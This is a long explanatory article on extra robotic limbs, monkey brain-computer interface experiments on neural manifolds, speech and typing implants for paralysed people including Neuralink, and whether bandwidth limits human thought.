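About one person in 500 is born with more than five fingers on a hand. Mehring, Akselrod and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented manipulation ability in humans with six-fingered hands*, studied a 17-year-old and his mother, who both had a fully formed extra finger between the thumb and index finger of each hand. A scan of the son's right hand showed that the finger had its own muscles and nerves. When he moved it, his touch and motor cortex produced a pattern of activity distinct from those for his other fingers. (The researchers could not scan his mother because she had a metal dental implant.)

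Both could move the finger independently and pinch things between it and any other finger. They also played a video game that required pressing six keys at the right moments, at increasing speeds. Over five days of practice, they did as well with one six-fingered hand as with five fingers of that hand and one of the other. Their fingers moved as fast as other people's, and the researchers saw no sign that any other movement was impaired.

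This is a fully independent extra finger, and it shows that a human brain can control more moving parts than usual without controlling the others less well. But these two people, who came from one family, had advantages that an adult who straps on a device lacks. Their extra fingers were unusually well formed, and their brains had developed along with the necessary nerves and muscles since before birth.

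People with a robotic finger have to control it with muscles they already have. *Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb* used magnetic pulses to measure the signals passing from the motor cortex to the arm and hand while people imagined grasping objects. After a few minutes of training with a robotic thumb, people sent a different mixture of signals to their forearm and hand muscles. They had quickly found a new way to coordinate these muscles, but had not gained a new channel of control.

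### A third arm controlled by brain signals

A robotic limb controlled directly by the brain might not need to borrow a muscle. In 2018, Christian Penaloza and Shuichi Nishio tested this with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Discover's *What Would You Do With a Third, Mind-Controlled, Robotic Limb?* describes how 15 people used a robotic arm to grasp a bottle while balancing a ball on a board with their own hands. Participants imagined the movement, and the arm moved when the signal passed a threshold.

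The typical participant succeeded about 73% of the time while balancing the ball, but participants fell into two groups, with the better group succeeding 85% of the time and the worse group only 53%. Even the better group had just one extra control, which made the arm grasp or let go.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive control of supernumerary robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded neural interface*, tried to provide four commands. Imagined movements are hard to detect when the brain is also controlling real ones, so the team used attention instead. Ten people wore four vibrators on their arms, each of which stood for a command such as picking up a cup. The vibrators buzzed in random order, and participants gave a command by attending to its vibrator and ignoring the others. When people notice an event they have been waiting for, the voltage at the scalp rises about a third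 of a second later. A decoder used this rise to identify which buzz the person was attending to.

While balancing a ball on a tray with both hands, participants sent the correct command 53% of the time on the first day and 70% on the third. They balanced the ball about as well as they did without the interface, though with only ten participants, a small decline could easily have gone undetected. In filmed demonstrations, one participant used the system to make two robotic arms fetch balls and put a straw in a cup.

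Jia and colleagues distinguish augmentation "by transfer", which takes control from another body part, from augmentation "by extension", which adds control without taking any away. They present their system as the second kind, and it does leave every muscle free. But the brain's response to the chosen buzz was about a third smaller when people were also balancing the ball, and Jia and colleagues attribute this to the extra mental demand. The system seems to take up attention instead of a limb, which is a bigger drawback for anyone who hopes to think better.

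It also gives much less control than a natural arm. People adjust their own arms continuously, whereas these participants chose from four commands and the robot computed the movements. A single round of four buzzes takes 1.6 seconds, which is too long for catching a falling cup.

People can also control an extra limb with their breathing. Dominijanni, Pinheiro and colleagues (2023), in *Human motor augmentation with an extra robotic arm without functional interference*, found that beginners succeeded 74% of the time with an extra arm, and that experienced users did better. According to EPFL, the researchers' university, the system reads movements of the diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, and leaves the rest of the body free (*Cognitive strategies to augment the body with an extra robotic arm*, 2023). But people also need the diaphragm to talk, so a surgeon giving instructions to a nurse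 might find the third arm hard to control.

### Feeling an extra limb and controlling one

People can feel that an artificial limb is theirs without being able to move it. In Guterstam, Petkova and Ehrsson's *The Illusion of Owning a Third Arm* (2011), participants saw a rubber right hand lying beside their real one. In illusions of this kind, an experimenter touches both hands in the same way at the same time. Participants reported feeling that they had two right hands, and their skin showed a stress response when someone threatened the rubber one. They couldn't move the rubber hand, so even a strong feeling of ownership isn't evidence that the brain has learned to control an extra limb.

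People can also control extra body parts in virtual reality, but they usually do so by moving parts they already have. *Bodily ownership of an independent supernumerary limb* notes that people in earlier studies of ownership controlled extra hands, arms, fingers and a tail this way. The same is true of Eagleman's example of a virtual third arm.

An extra limb can be useful even if an existing limb has to control it. In one experiment, 13 people moved a third virtual hand with a foot while using their own two hands in games such as catching falling objects. They learned quickly and did not favour any of the three hands. *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration*, a review, cites a finding that people preferred three hands to two for demanding tasks. Someone sitting down isn't using their feet for much, so they give up little by using one to control a third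 hand.

### How strange can a body be?

People adapt quickly to bodies with strange shapes. They can use an extra thumb on the wrong side of the hand within minutes and learn to fly with virtual wings within a week. In both cases they learn new effects of movements they can already make, as they do when learning to ride a bicycle. The claim that brains can adapt to any body is fairly well supported, at least for simple devices, if "any body" means any arrangement of parts that people can control with their existing movements.

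The evidence that people can adapt to a body with more parts to control at once is much weaker. Only the six-fingered people clearly had an independent extra part, and they had grown up with it. The EEG experiments are a partial exception, because they added commands without taking over any muscle, but those commands were few and slow. An eight-armed, octopus-like body would be easy to display in a headset. Its user could control the arms in turn, move several together, or leave most of the control to software, but nobody has shown that an adult can learn to control eight arms independently.

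Software could make an extra arm very capable, since a person might only have to choose a cup and let the robot plan the reach and grip. But the more the software does, the less we can learn from the arm's performance about how far the brain can adapt.

Electrodes inside the brain could provide better control signals than electrodes on the scalp. Dominijanni and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys and people learned to control a device with neurons in the motor cortex without impairing their own movements. This is closer to controlling an independent extra limb than anything people have done with their toes. But the surgery is currently too risky for healthy people, and monkeys find some new patterns of brain activity much harder to produce than others.

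## Monkeys trained to produce unfamiliar patterns of brain activity

Someone who controls a robotic thumb with a toe already knows how to press with that toe, so experiments on monkeys with brain implants come closer to testing whether a brain can learn an arbitrary link to a device. Researchers record neurons in a monkey's motor cortex and choose a rule that turns their activity into the movement of a cursor. The monkey then has to discover how to move the cursor. Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) points out that nobody knows the rule by which brain activity moves an arm. With a brain-computer interface, researchers choose the rule, so they know exactly which activity would succeed.

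Monkeys can learn some rules in an hour or two but fail to learn others in a whole day. About a week of careful training can help them learn the harder ones.

### How a monkey moves the cursor

Much of this work comes from a group at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler, Quick and colleagues studied two adult rhesus macaques, each with a grid of 96 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the arm. One electrode may pick up several neighbouring neurons, so they treated the spikes on each electrode as one "unit". They used 85 to 91 units a day.

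The cursor started in the middle of a screen, and a target appeared at one of eight positions around it. If the cursor reached the target within 7.5 seconds, the monkey got juice. About 22 times a second, a computer counted the spikes in each unit and used the counts to update the cursor's velocity. The monkey's arms were loosely restrained and hardly moved.

Each day, the researchers first fitted the decoder to the monkey over about 80 trials. With this "intuitive" decoder, the monkeys hit nearly every target in about a second, without having to learn anything. After a few hundred trials, the researchers changed the decoder without warning.

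### A plane inside a volume

Suppose the electrodes recorded only three neurons. At any moment their firing rates are three numbers, which mark a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. If the neurons fired independently, the points recorded over an hour would fill a volume.

But neurons in a network affect one another and share inputs. Suppose neurons 1 and 3 receive the same input and therefore rise and fall together, while neuron 2 varies separately. All the points then lie close to a plane, the one on which neurons 1 and 3 have equal activity. Most of the volume stays empty. Neuroscientists call this plane the intrinsic manifold. ("Manifold" is a mathematical term for a surface, which can have any number of dimensions.)

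The space has about 90 dimensions, one for each unit. Sadtler and colleagues looked for groups of units whose activity rose and fell together, and described the monkeys' activity as a mixture of ten such shared patterns, so their manifold had ten dimensions. The best number varied from day to day between 4 and 16, but ten was always nearly as good.

The manifold presumably reflects the wiring of the motor cortex, but it also depends on what the monkey is doing. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, which presents a computer model of these experiments, notes that simple tasks may produce simple activity. A monkey that only has to reach eight targets may not show all the patterns of activity its motor cortex can produce.

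### Changing the rule

For three neurons and a cursor that moves only left or right, a linear decoder is

v = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where v is the cursor's speed to the right, each x is a neuron's firing rate above or below its usual level, and each w is a weight that the researchers choose.

Under the rule v = ½x₁ + ½x₃, the speed v is 10 if neurons 1 and 3 both fire 10 spikes a second above their usual rate and neuron 2 fires 4 above. If the rule changes to v = x₂, the same activity gives a speed of 4, and the monkey has to steer with neuron 2 instead of neurons 1 and 3. It can already vary neuron 2, so it can steer this way with activity on the plane.

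But if the rule is v = x₁ − x₃, the same activity gives 10 − 10 = 0, and so does every other point on the plane. To move the cursor, the monkey has to make neurons 1 and 3 fire at different rates, even though its brain's wiring keeps them firing together.

The full decoder works in the same way. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, it is

vₜ = Mvₜ₋₁ + KLxₜ

Here xₜ is the list of about 90 spike counts at time t. The matrix L condenses them into the strengths of the ten shared patterns, and K converts those ten numbers into a horizontal and a vertical velocity. The first term carries over most of the previous velocity so the cursor moves smoothly.

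The researchers changed the rule within the manifold by shuffling the ten patterns after the condensing step, replacing KL with KPL, where P is the shuffle. Pattern 3 might now push the cursor the way pattern 7 used to. They changed the rule outside the manifold by shuffling the units before the condensing step, replacing KL with KLQ, where Q is the shuffle of units. The decoder then treated one unit's spikes as if they came from another, so it responded to combinations the monkey didn't naturally produce. The rule v = x₁ − x₃ is an extreme case. In the experiment, the researchers avoided changes that would make the cursor impossible to control, so familiar activity could still move it somewhat.

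### What the monkeys could learn in a day

Sadtler and colleagues analysed 42 sessions with a change within the manifold and 54 with a change outside it. The monkeys had 400 or 600 trials to adapt. The researchers scored learning from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (a return to the original performance). The monkeys regained good control after changes within the manifold but mostly stayed clumsy after changes outside it. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a million for one monkey and one time in a thousand for the other.

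When the researchers restored the original rule, the monkeys that had adapted to a change within the manifold briefly steered badly, as people do when they take off distorting glasses. This after-effect, a sign of real learning, was much weaker after changes outside the manifold, although the difference was statistically clear in only one monkey.

The difference in learning remained when the researchers matched the two types of change for other things that might have made the second type harder: how badly performance fell at first, how far the new rule was from the old one, and how much individual units would have to change. For one monkey, they also limited both types to the same number of possible shuffles, about 3.6 million.

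In a release from NICHD, a US health research institute that funded the work, Patrick Sadtler compared the changed rule to turning a computer mouse upside down in someone's hand. The comparison best fits the changes within the manifold, because a person with an upside-down mouse can still make every movement needed and only has to learn what each one does.

### Old patterns for new purposes

In 2018, Matthew Golub, Byron Yu and colleagues analysed 48 sessions in which three monkeys learned changes within the manifold. The monkeys reused almost exactly the same patterns as before, but used them for different directions. A pattern that had once accompanied an attempt to move the cursor left might now accompany an attempt to move it up. The best strategy would have been to produce new patterns on the manifold that suited the new rule.

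This also explains why the monkeys never quite regained their original speed. Some directions needed patterns that were not in the old collection, and the monkeys performed close to the best that the collection allowed. They had good reason to improve further, since faster movements brought the juice sooner. Someone typing on a keyboard with rearranged letters similarly uses familiar finger movements to get new results.

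Learning a new rule need not make a monkey worse at an old one. Losey, Hennig and Oby (2024) found that when monkeys returned to a familiar rule after practising a new one, their brain activity kept a trace of the new learning. They still controlled the cursor well, because the trace lay mainly in aspects of the activity that the familiar decoder did not use. In the three-neuron example, the rule v = ½x₁ + ½x₃ does not include neuron 2, so that neuron's activity can change without affecting the cursor. A brain could plausibly store skills for several devices in this way, even in one patch of cortex.

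### A week of small steps

Sadtler and colleagues suspected that monkeys might learn rules outside the manifold if they had more than a day. Emily Oby and other members of the group tested this in work published in 2019. *Method of Incremental Training to Create New Patterns of Physiological Control Signals* (2021), a patent application based on that work, describes training two monkeys, with about 90 units each.

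The researchers introduced the new rule gradually. Each intermediate decoder was a weighted mixture,

D = (1 − a)D₀ + aD₁

where D₀ is the familiar decoder, D₁ is the one the monkey has to learn, and a rises from 0 to 1. When the monkey succeeded often enough with one mixture, it moved on to the next. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Brain changes when mastering new skills*, the monkeys could control the cursor under the new rule after about a week. Progress was uneven, with bad days followed by recoveries.

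Both the time and the small steps mattered. Several days of practice with the full change gave inconsistent results, and small steps within a single day did not work.

To check that the monkeys' activity was new, the researchers took every pattern recorded before training and calculated how fast it would have moved the cursor under the new rule. The highest speed in each direction was the "neural speed limit". After training, the cursor often exceeded this limit, which required patterns that had not occurred in the earlier recordings. As these new patterns became more common over the days, the cursor moved faster and straighter towards the targets.

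Some of the new patterns kept the old relationships between units but had firing rates outside the earlier range. Others broke those relationships and fell outside the manifold. In the three-neuron example, the first kind would be neurons 1 and 3 firing together more strongly than ever before, and the second would be neuron 1 firing without neuron 3.

The patterns were "new" only in the sense that they had not appeared during the first day's cursor task. The monkeys may have produced some of them before, perhaps while climbing or picking up food. But they learned to produce them on purpose under a rule they had never encountered, which is strong evidence that the limit found in 2014 was partly a limit on how fast they could learn. Steven Chase, one of the project's leaders, thinks extended practice builds new connections between neurons. That is a reasonable guess, but electrodes that count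 spikes cannot detect new connections directly.

### Activity that would not run backwards

A rule can also require the monkey to produce patterns in a particular order. In many models of the brain, a network's present activity largely determines what it will do next. If so, a monkey might be able to produce patterns A, B and C in that order but not in reverse.

Oby, Alan Degenhart and colleagues tested this in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025). They recorded the path that activity in the monkeys' motor cortex naturally took, then challenged the animals to make it follow the same path backwards. The monkeys could not do it, even though, as Carnegie Mellon University reports, they could see their progress and were rewarded for success. In one task, the researchers put an extra target on the reversed path. According to fmread's summary of the study, the activity started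 along its natural route, then hooked back towards the target.

This constraint is stricter than the manifold, because the monkeys could already produce every pattern on the reversed path. But the experiment did not include training equivalent to the week of small steps. In the commentary *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) describes the finding as showing that these sequences "cannot change rapidly". Weeks of gradual training might change them, but nobody has yet shown whether they would.

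### People with altered decoders

The closest human experiment used electrodes in an area of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, that helps plan grasping. Sakellaridi (2019) altered the link between one participant's neurons and the cursor they controlled. The participant compensated for some changes by aiming away from the target. If the cursor veers clockwise, for example, you can aim anticlockwise of the target. When no such strategy could work, the neurons did not adapt. Sakellaridi acknowledges that more training might have helped.

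A result from one person cannot show what people in general can learn, but this one resembles the monkeys' first day with a difficult rule. It also suggests how the easy rules are learned so quickly. A monkey or person who re-aims needs no new circuit in the recorded area, because a different intention is enough to produce a different familiar pattern.

Scalp recordings suggest more flexibility. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba, 2022) found that the manifold of activity across the whole head changed shape as people learned to use an EEG-based BCI. But each scalp electrode adds up signals from an enormous number of neurons, so a change in attention or strategy could alter the manifold's shape even if every group of neurons kept its old patterns of joint activity.

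Practice also helps patients whose decoders are designed to fit them. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (2026) followed a paralysed man who typed by attempting finger movements. He became about three times as fast, while the decoder's accuracy stayed the same and his brain activity became more compact. But he was relearning to type, and the researchers readjusted the decoder every day to follow changes in his signals. The monkeys had a harder task because they had to adapt to a decoder that was not adjusted to suit them.

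### Wiring or practice?

These results could mean that the wiring of an adult brain sets hard limits on the activity it can produce, or that the monkeys failed because they had too little time or the wrong kind of training.

Computer models support parts of both. *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* found that a simulated network needs much larger changes in its connections to produce patterns outside its manifold than to rearrange patterns within it. If large changes take long practice, this would explain why monkeys failed in a day but succeeded in a week. In *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, the simulated network also had to learn what its errors meant. A monkey can see that the cursor has missed, but not which of its neurons were responsible. On this account, part of the problem is poor feedback, which a better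 training method might improve.

The decoder's design may also matter. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) predicts that brains will recover better from changes outside the manifold if the decoder tracks how the manifold changes. In the paper's simulations, performance fell when the decoder could adapt but its estimate of the manifold was frozen. The paper proposes testing the prediction with a BCI.

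An animal can learn to control a device with a single neuron without producing activity outside the manifold, so this kind of learning doesn't show that the limits are weak. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (2026), ten mice learned to control a device with one neuron that the researchers had chosen, typically improving within about seven minutes. Under the rule v = x₁, an animal can raise the activity of neurons 1 and 3 together as it always has, because the decoder ignores neuron 3. A mouse that learns to control one neuron may therefore also be changing the activity of hundreds of others.

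The other finding is harder to explain away. When monkeys learned to reach with their real arms against a force that pushed the hand sideways, activity in the motor cortex before each reach shifted in a direction that implied new patterns. The shift persisted after the force was removed and the movements were mostly back to normal. So new patterns can appear during short-term learning of a natural movement, even though Golub and colleagues found hardly any when monkeys learned to control a cursor. Perhaps the brain gets better information about its errors from a moving arm than from a cursor.

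The second reading now seems more likely for the manifold, since the monkeys learned to produce activity outside it after a week of suitable training. Gurnani and CaycoGajic (2023) also expect manifolds to be flexible over long training, because connections between neurons change. The order of activity may still be a hard limit. Neither reading fits Eagleman's claim that brains "just figure out" whatever body they have. The monkeys needed a week of carefully graded training to relearn the simple task of moving a dot to one of eight places, which they had done in a second with a decoder that suited them.

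The easiest solution for implant designers is to fit the decoder to the patient's existing patterns of brain activity. Such a decoder can work on the first day because it relies on commands the brain can already form.

### From moving to thinking

Sadtler and colleagues suggest that similar constraints may apply to thought. Combining familiar ideas in a new way might use new patterns within the manifold of the relevant brain areas, while creating a new kind of idea might require patterns outside it. This is speculation, since their experiment measured only how monkeys moved a cursor.

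Brain areas used in reasoning do change with learning. In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (2017), researchers followed neurons in mice for a month and saw new patterns emerge as the mice learned new associations. When two monkeys trained on memory tasks, the relationships between neurons in their prefrontal cortex changed. *Long-term learning transforms prefrontal cortex representations during working memory* reports changes in the prefrontal cortex of three people who trained for three months. *Neural excursions from manifold structure explain patterns of learning*, a brain-scanning study, found that people's activity outside the usual manifold was related to how they learned and relearned a movement task over two days. Some of that activity was in networks involved in thinking.

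These studies make it unlikely that the areas involved in thinking are more rigid than the motor cortex. But they did not test whether those areas can learn an arbitrary rule imposed by a device. The prefrontal cortex might be more flexible, since people constantly use it for unfamiliar tasks. It might also be more easily disrupted, because a pattern that helps with a device could interfere with a memory or plan that depends on the same neurons.

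The training method may be the greater obstacle. The monkeys aimed for a target on a screen hundreds of times a day and found out within seconds whether they had reached it. The researchers knew which patterns would move the cursor correctly, so they could guide the animals towards those patterns in small steps. Nobody knows which patterns would amount to a better argument or a deeper understanding, so nobody could train reasoning this way.

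## Implants that let paralysed people type and speak, and how fast they are

Implants for paralysed people mostly avoid the problem the monkeys faced, because engineers fit the decoder to the user's existing brain activity. One man who could no longer speak intelligibly has used such an implant at home for well over a year, communicating at about a third of the speed of ordinary conversation.

Elon Musk hopes implants will also give healthy people a link to computers that is fast enough for them to keep up with AI. Whether this would work depends both on how fast implants can get and on whether a slow connection is what limits human thinking.

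### From cursors to speech

Before 2020, people with implants mostly typed by moving a cursor over an on-screen keyboard or clicking to choose letters. One participant typed 27 correct characters a minute, according to the review *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* (2026). Another had late-stage ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and averaged two letters a minute.

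In 2021, a man paralysed by a spinal injury did much better by attempting to write by hand. A decoder turned his attempts into text at 90 characters a minute, with 94.1% of characters correct, or 99% with autocorrect. The man in *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* typed by attempting finger movements and eventually reached 110 characters a minute, or about 22 words. He had 384 electrodes, and his decoder distinguished 30 attempted movements (extending, bending or curling each of ten fingers), each of which stood for a key or command.

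Implants can also provide continuous control. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (2025) describes a paralysed man who moved three groups of virtual fingers independently, with the thumb moving in two dimensions. He hit 76 targets a minute and then used the same finger movements to fly a virtual drone through rings.

Speech implants are faster because people normally speak faster than they write. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* that a participant with ALS communicated at 62 words a minute, 3.4 times the previous record. The decoder got 23.8% of words wrong when it chose from 125,000 words, and 9.1% wrong when it chose from 50. Another team reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, according to the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable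 Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025). The same review puts smartphone typing at 36 words a minute and conversation at 160.

The electrodes in these devices pick up commands that the motor cortex would normally send to the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box, not the person's private thoughts. Several times a second, the decoder estimates the probability of each of the 39 basic sounds of American English. A language model then finds the words that best fit those sounds and one another. If the signals for "b" and "p" are hard to tell apart, it can still rank "bread and butter" above "bread and putter". Willett and colleagues found that the motor cortex still had a detailed pattern for each sound years after their participant became paralysed, much as amputees' brains keep the map of a missing hand.

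### Nearly two years of use

The most thorough test of a speech implant began in the summer of 2023, when surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of a 45-year-old man's motor cortex. He had ALS and could still move his eyes and, to some extent, his neck. Without the implant, he typed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and could speak 6.8 words a minute through someone trained to understand him.

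Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, report that he went on to use the implant for more than 3,800 hours. Once his carers were allowed to set it up without a researcher present, he used it on 364 of 397 days. He communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. A synthetic voice that resembled his own could read his sentences aloud.

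When he repeated sentences shown on a screen, the best decoder got 99.2% of the words right. In his own conversations, the decoder got 53% of his sentences completely right at the first attempt, and he corrected another 13%. He rated 26% as mostly correct, which left about 8% wrong. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so a decoder that got 99% of words right, with its errors spread evenly, would have got about nine sentences in ten completely right. But in conversation he chose his own topics, was sometimes tired, and did not always have the best decoder. He also marked a sentence as wrong if "cats" came out as "cat".

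Wires ran through his skull to a cart of computers. His carers took about 20 minutes to set up the system each day, and he could not use it away from home. He still preferred it to his other ways of communicating. One person's experience cannot show how well the same implant would work for others.

### Neuralink and its rivals in December 2026

Neuralink's implant is about the size of a coin and sits in the skull. It communicates with a computer wirelessly, with no wires through the skin. Its 1,024 electrodes are on fine, flexible threads that a robot sews into the cortex.

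Vance describes the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who got his implant on 28 January 2024. An accident had left him paralysed from the neck down, and he had been tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth. The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the implant only sends his intended movements to a computer. He sees or hears any answer from an AI system on that computer, as anyone else would.

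On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved a trial called LINK for people with ALS. The company calls it the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study that provides the main evidence for a regulator's decision on whether a company may sell a device. Neuralink's implant is still experimental, and more than 30 people had received it by the time of the announcement (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, 2026). These earlier participants were in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the company has not disclosed how many people it wants to enrol in the new trial (Faisal, *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial*, 2026).

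Most published results come from other companies' hardware. The 2025 review *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* covers 15 studies of electrodes placed inside the cortex. All of them used electrodes from Blackrock Neurotech, as did Card and colleagues. Paradromics is developing another implant that records inside the cortex. Synchron puts its electrodes in a blood vessel next to the motor cortex, so surgeons do not have to open the skull. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the brain's surface. Designs that stay outside the brain tissue are gentler but generally cannot record single neurons.

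### Better decoders or better users?

Much of the progress in these implants has come from better software rather than the brain's own adaptability, so it is limited evidence that people can learn to use almost any hardware.

The decoder used by Card's participant learned from each sentence he confirmed as correct, adjusting in the background as his signals drifted. A new cursor decoder cut the time he needed to gain control each day from two minutes to less than one. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the word error rate fell from 23.8% in Willett's study to less than 1% in Card's, though the studies had different participants, and Card's participant spoke much more slowly during his most accurate tests.

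His largest gain in speed came from choosing to mouth words silently instead of making sounds as he tried to speak. This was a less tiring way to use movements he had known since childhood, and his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. In tests, silent speech was somewhat less accurate, with 96.5% of words correct compared with over 99% when he made sounds.

His brain shows little sign of having reorganised around the implant. On three of the four groups of electrodes, the pattern of activity during speech stayed fairly similar for more than 18 months. This measure compares only how strongly each electrode's signal changes when he speaks, so it could miss finer changes.

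The clearest evidence that a user learned is still the typist's increase in speed, from 34 to 91 characters a minute over seven sessions, while the decoder's error rate stayed around 10%. Most of that improvement probably came from his own learning. But the decoder had more examples to learn from at each session, which may have helped to stop errors from rising as he typed faster, since faster typing should be harder to decode.

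Credit for these gains cannot be divided exactly between users and decoders, because both changed together in each case. Roughly, decoders account for most of the gains in accuracy, and users for much of the gains in speed. Card's participant used speech movements he already knew, whereas the typist learned a new motor skill, typing through an implant.

### How to measure the speed of an implant

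Words per minute cannot be compared directly with clicks on a screen, so researchers convert both to bits per second. For a task in which someone selects squares on a grid, *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* gives a common formula:

B = log₂(N) × max(S − F, 0) / T

Here N is the number of squares, S the number of correct selections, F the number of failures and T the time in seconds. Each failure cancels one correct selection, as if the person had to go back and undo the mistake.

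Suppose someone makes 25 selections in a minute on a 14 by 14 grid of 196 squares, and gets 24 right. Each correct selection counts as log₂(196), or about 7.61 bits. The one wrong selection is subtracted from the 24 correct ones, so the bit rate is 7.61 × (24 − 1) / 60, or about 2.9 bits per second.

Card's participant averaged 2.90 with the implant on a grid of this size, but only 0.80 when he used an eye tracker to select squares by looking at them. On a grid of 36 larger squares, he averaged 2.59 with the eye tracker and 1.67 with the implant. The eye tracker also needs no surgery, so it was the better tool for large buttons, and he usually used it to operate the implant's menus.

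The choice of formula also matters. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* uses another common one, in which P is the proportion of correct selections and T the time for each:

B = [log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))] / T

The second formula gives almost the same answer for the example above. But if half of the 25 selections were wrong, the first formula would give zero and the second about 1.2 bits per second. Someone writing an email would make no progress, even though the selections would still carry some information about what they wanted.

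People pointing at targets in two dimensions with an ordinary computer mouse reach about 4.8 to 5.4 bits per second, according to *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*. This figure uses a third kind of formula, based on the size and distance of the targets, so it is only a rough guide. It suggests a good implant is perhaps half as fast as a mouse.

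For text, the calculation depends on how predictable the language is. A random choice among 26 letters would be worth 4.7 bits, but English letters are far from random. After "q", a reader can be almost certain of "u". On average, each character of English carries only about one bit. Counting five characters to a word, and ignoring errors, the speeds compare like this:

| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
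|---|---|---|
| Attempted handwriting with an implant | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Attempted typing with an implant, at best | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
| Average typist | 51 words a minute | 4.3 |
| Attempted speech with an implant, at home | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Very fast typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Speech at a comfortable pace for an audience | 160 words a minute | 13 |

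The figure for average typists comes from a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, described in The New York Times (2024). The best speech implant is about as fast as an average typist, though less accurate. All these rates are tiny compared with the capacity of the eye. The six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million.

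### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk has said that Neuralink's purpose is to create a "high-bandwidth interface to the brain" so that people can be "symbiotic with AI". Bandwidth is the amount of information a connection can carry each second. He said that communicating through your fingers is "just too slow".

The argument is appealing because most people have felt their thoughts run ahead of their typing. A computer can also send millions of bits in the time it takes someone to press a key, so the person seems to be the slow part when the two work together. If the delay comes from the fingers, a direct connection to the brain should fix it.

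But this works only if the brain can produce thoughts much faster than the fingers or mouth can express them. Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the brain cannot. They estimate that people take in, choose and act on information at only about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing. Meister told The Transmitter that one way to think of this rate is as the number of yes-or-no decisions a person can make in a second. Ten such decisions are enough to pick one option out of about 1,000.

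Their first example is the very fast typist in the table, who types two words a second. At five characters a word and one bit a character, that is 10 bits per second. They ignore how hard the typist hits each key, because it makes no difference to the text. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which suggests that they rely on the predictability of English and that finger speed is not the only limit.

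To separate perception from movement, Zheng and Meister looked at blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, in which competitors study the cube, then cover their eyes and solve it from memory. A cube has about 43 quintillion possible arrangements, and identifying one of them takes 65 bits. Tommy Cherry studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second that didn't depend on how fast he could move his fingers. He then took a similar time to solve it.

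Memory contests give similar results. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in nearly 18 bits per second. Another, who memorised 1,467 random ones and zeros in five minutes, took in about five bits per second. The game of Twenty Questions also suggests a similar rate. If 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify what someone has thought of, that person chose from about a million possibilities in a few seconds, which amounts to 20 bits.

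Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that a telephone would do just as well. They think the feeling of having far more to say than we can express is an illusion. We could think any of a thousand things in the next second, so we feel as if we are thinking all of them, but we can only think one at a time.

### Objections to the estimate

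The figure of "about 10" bits per second covers a wide range. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits per second for memorising digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. They also list 28 to 45 for reading, and 39 for speech in a study of 17 languages, which is three times their own figure for English. Part of that difference comes from how much of a language's predictability each calculation takes into account. A factor of four hardly matters compared with the billion bits entering the eye, but it matters more to someone designing an implant. Going from 10 to 40 bits per second would be a very noticeable improvement, though still nowhere near the speed of a computer.

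Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

Paradromics, which promotes high-data-rate implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, quantifies this objection in *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*. It counts 14 major groups of joints, allows each ten positions, and records them ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This is too high an estimate of the information in the movements people choose, because it treats every joint as free to jump to any position every tenth of a second. In reality, a bent elbow stays about as bent a moment later, and a walking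 person's joints move together in a familiar rhythm. But the company is right that controlling a body takes more information than naming an action.

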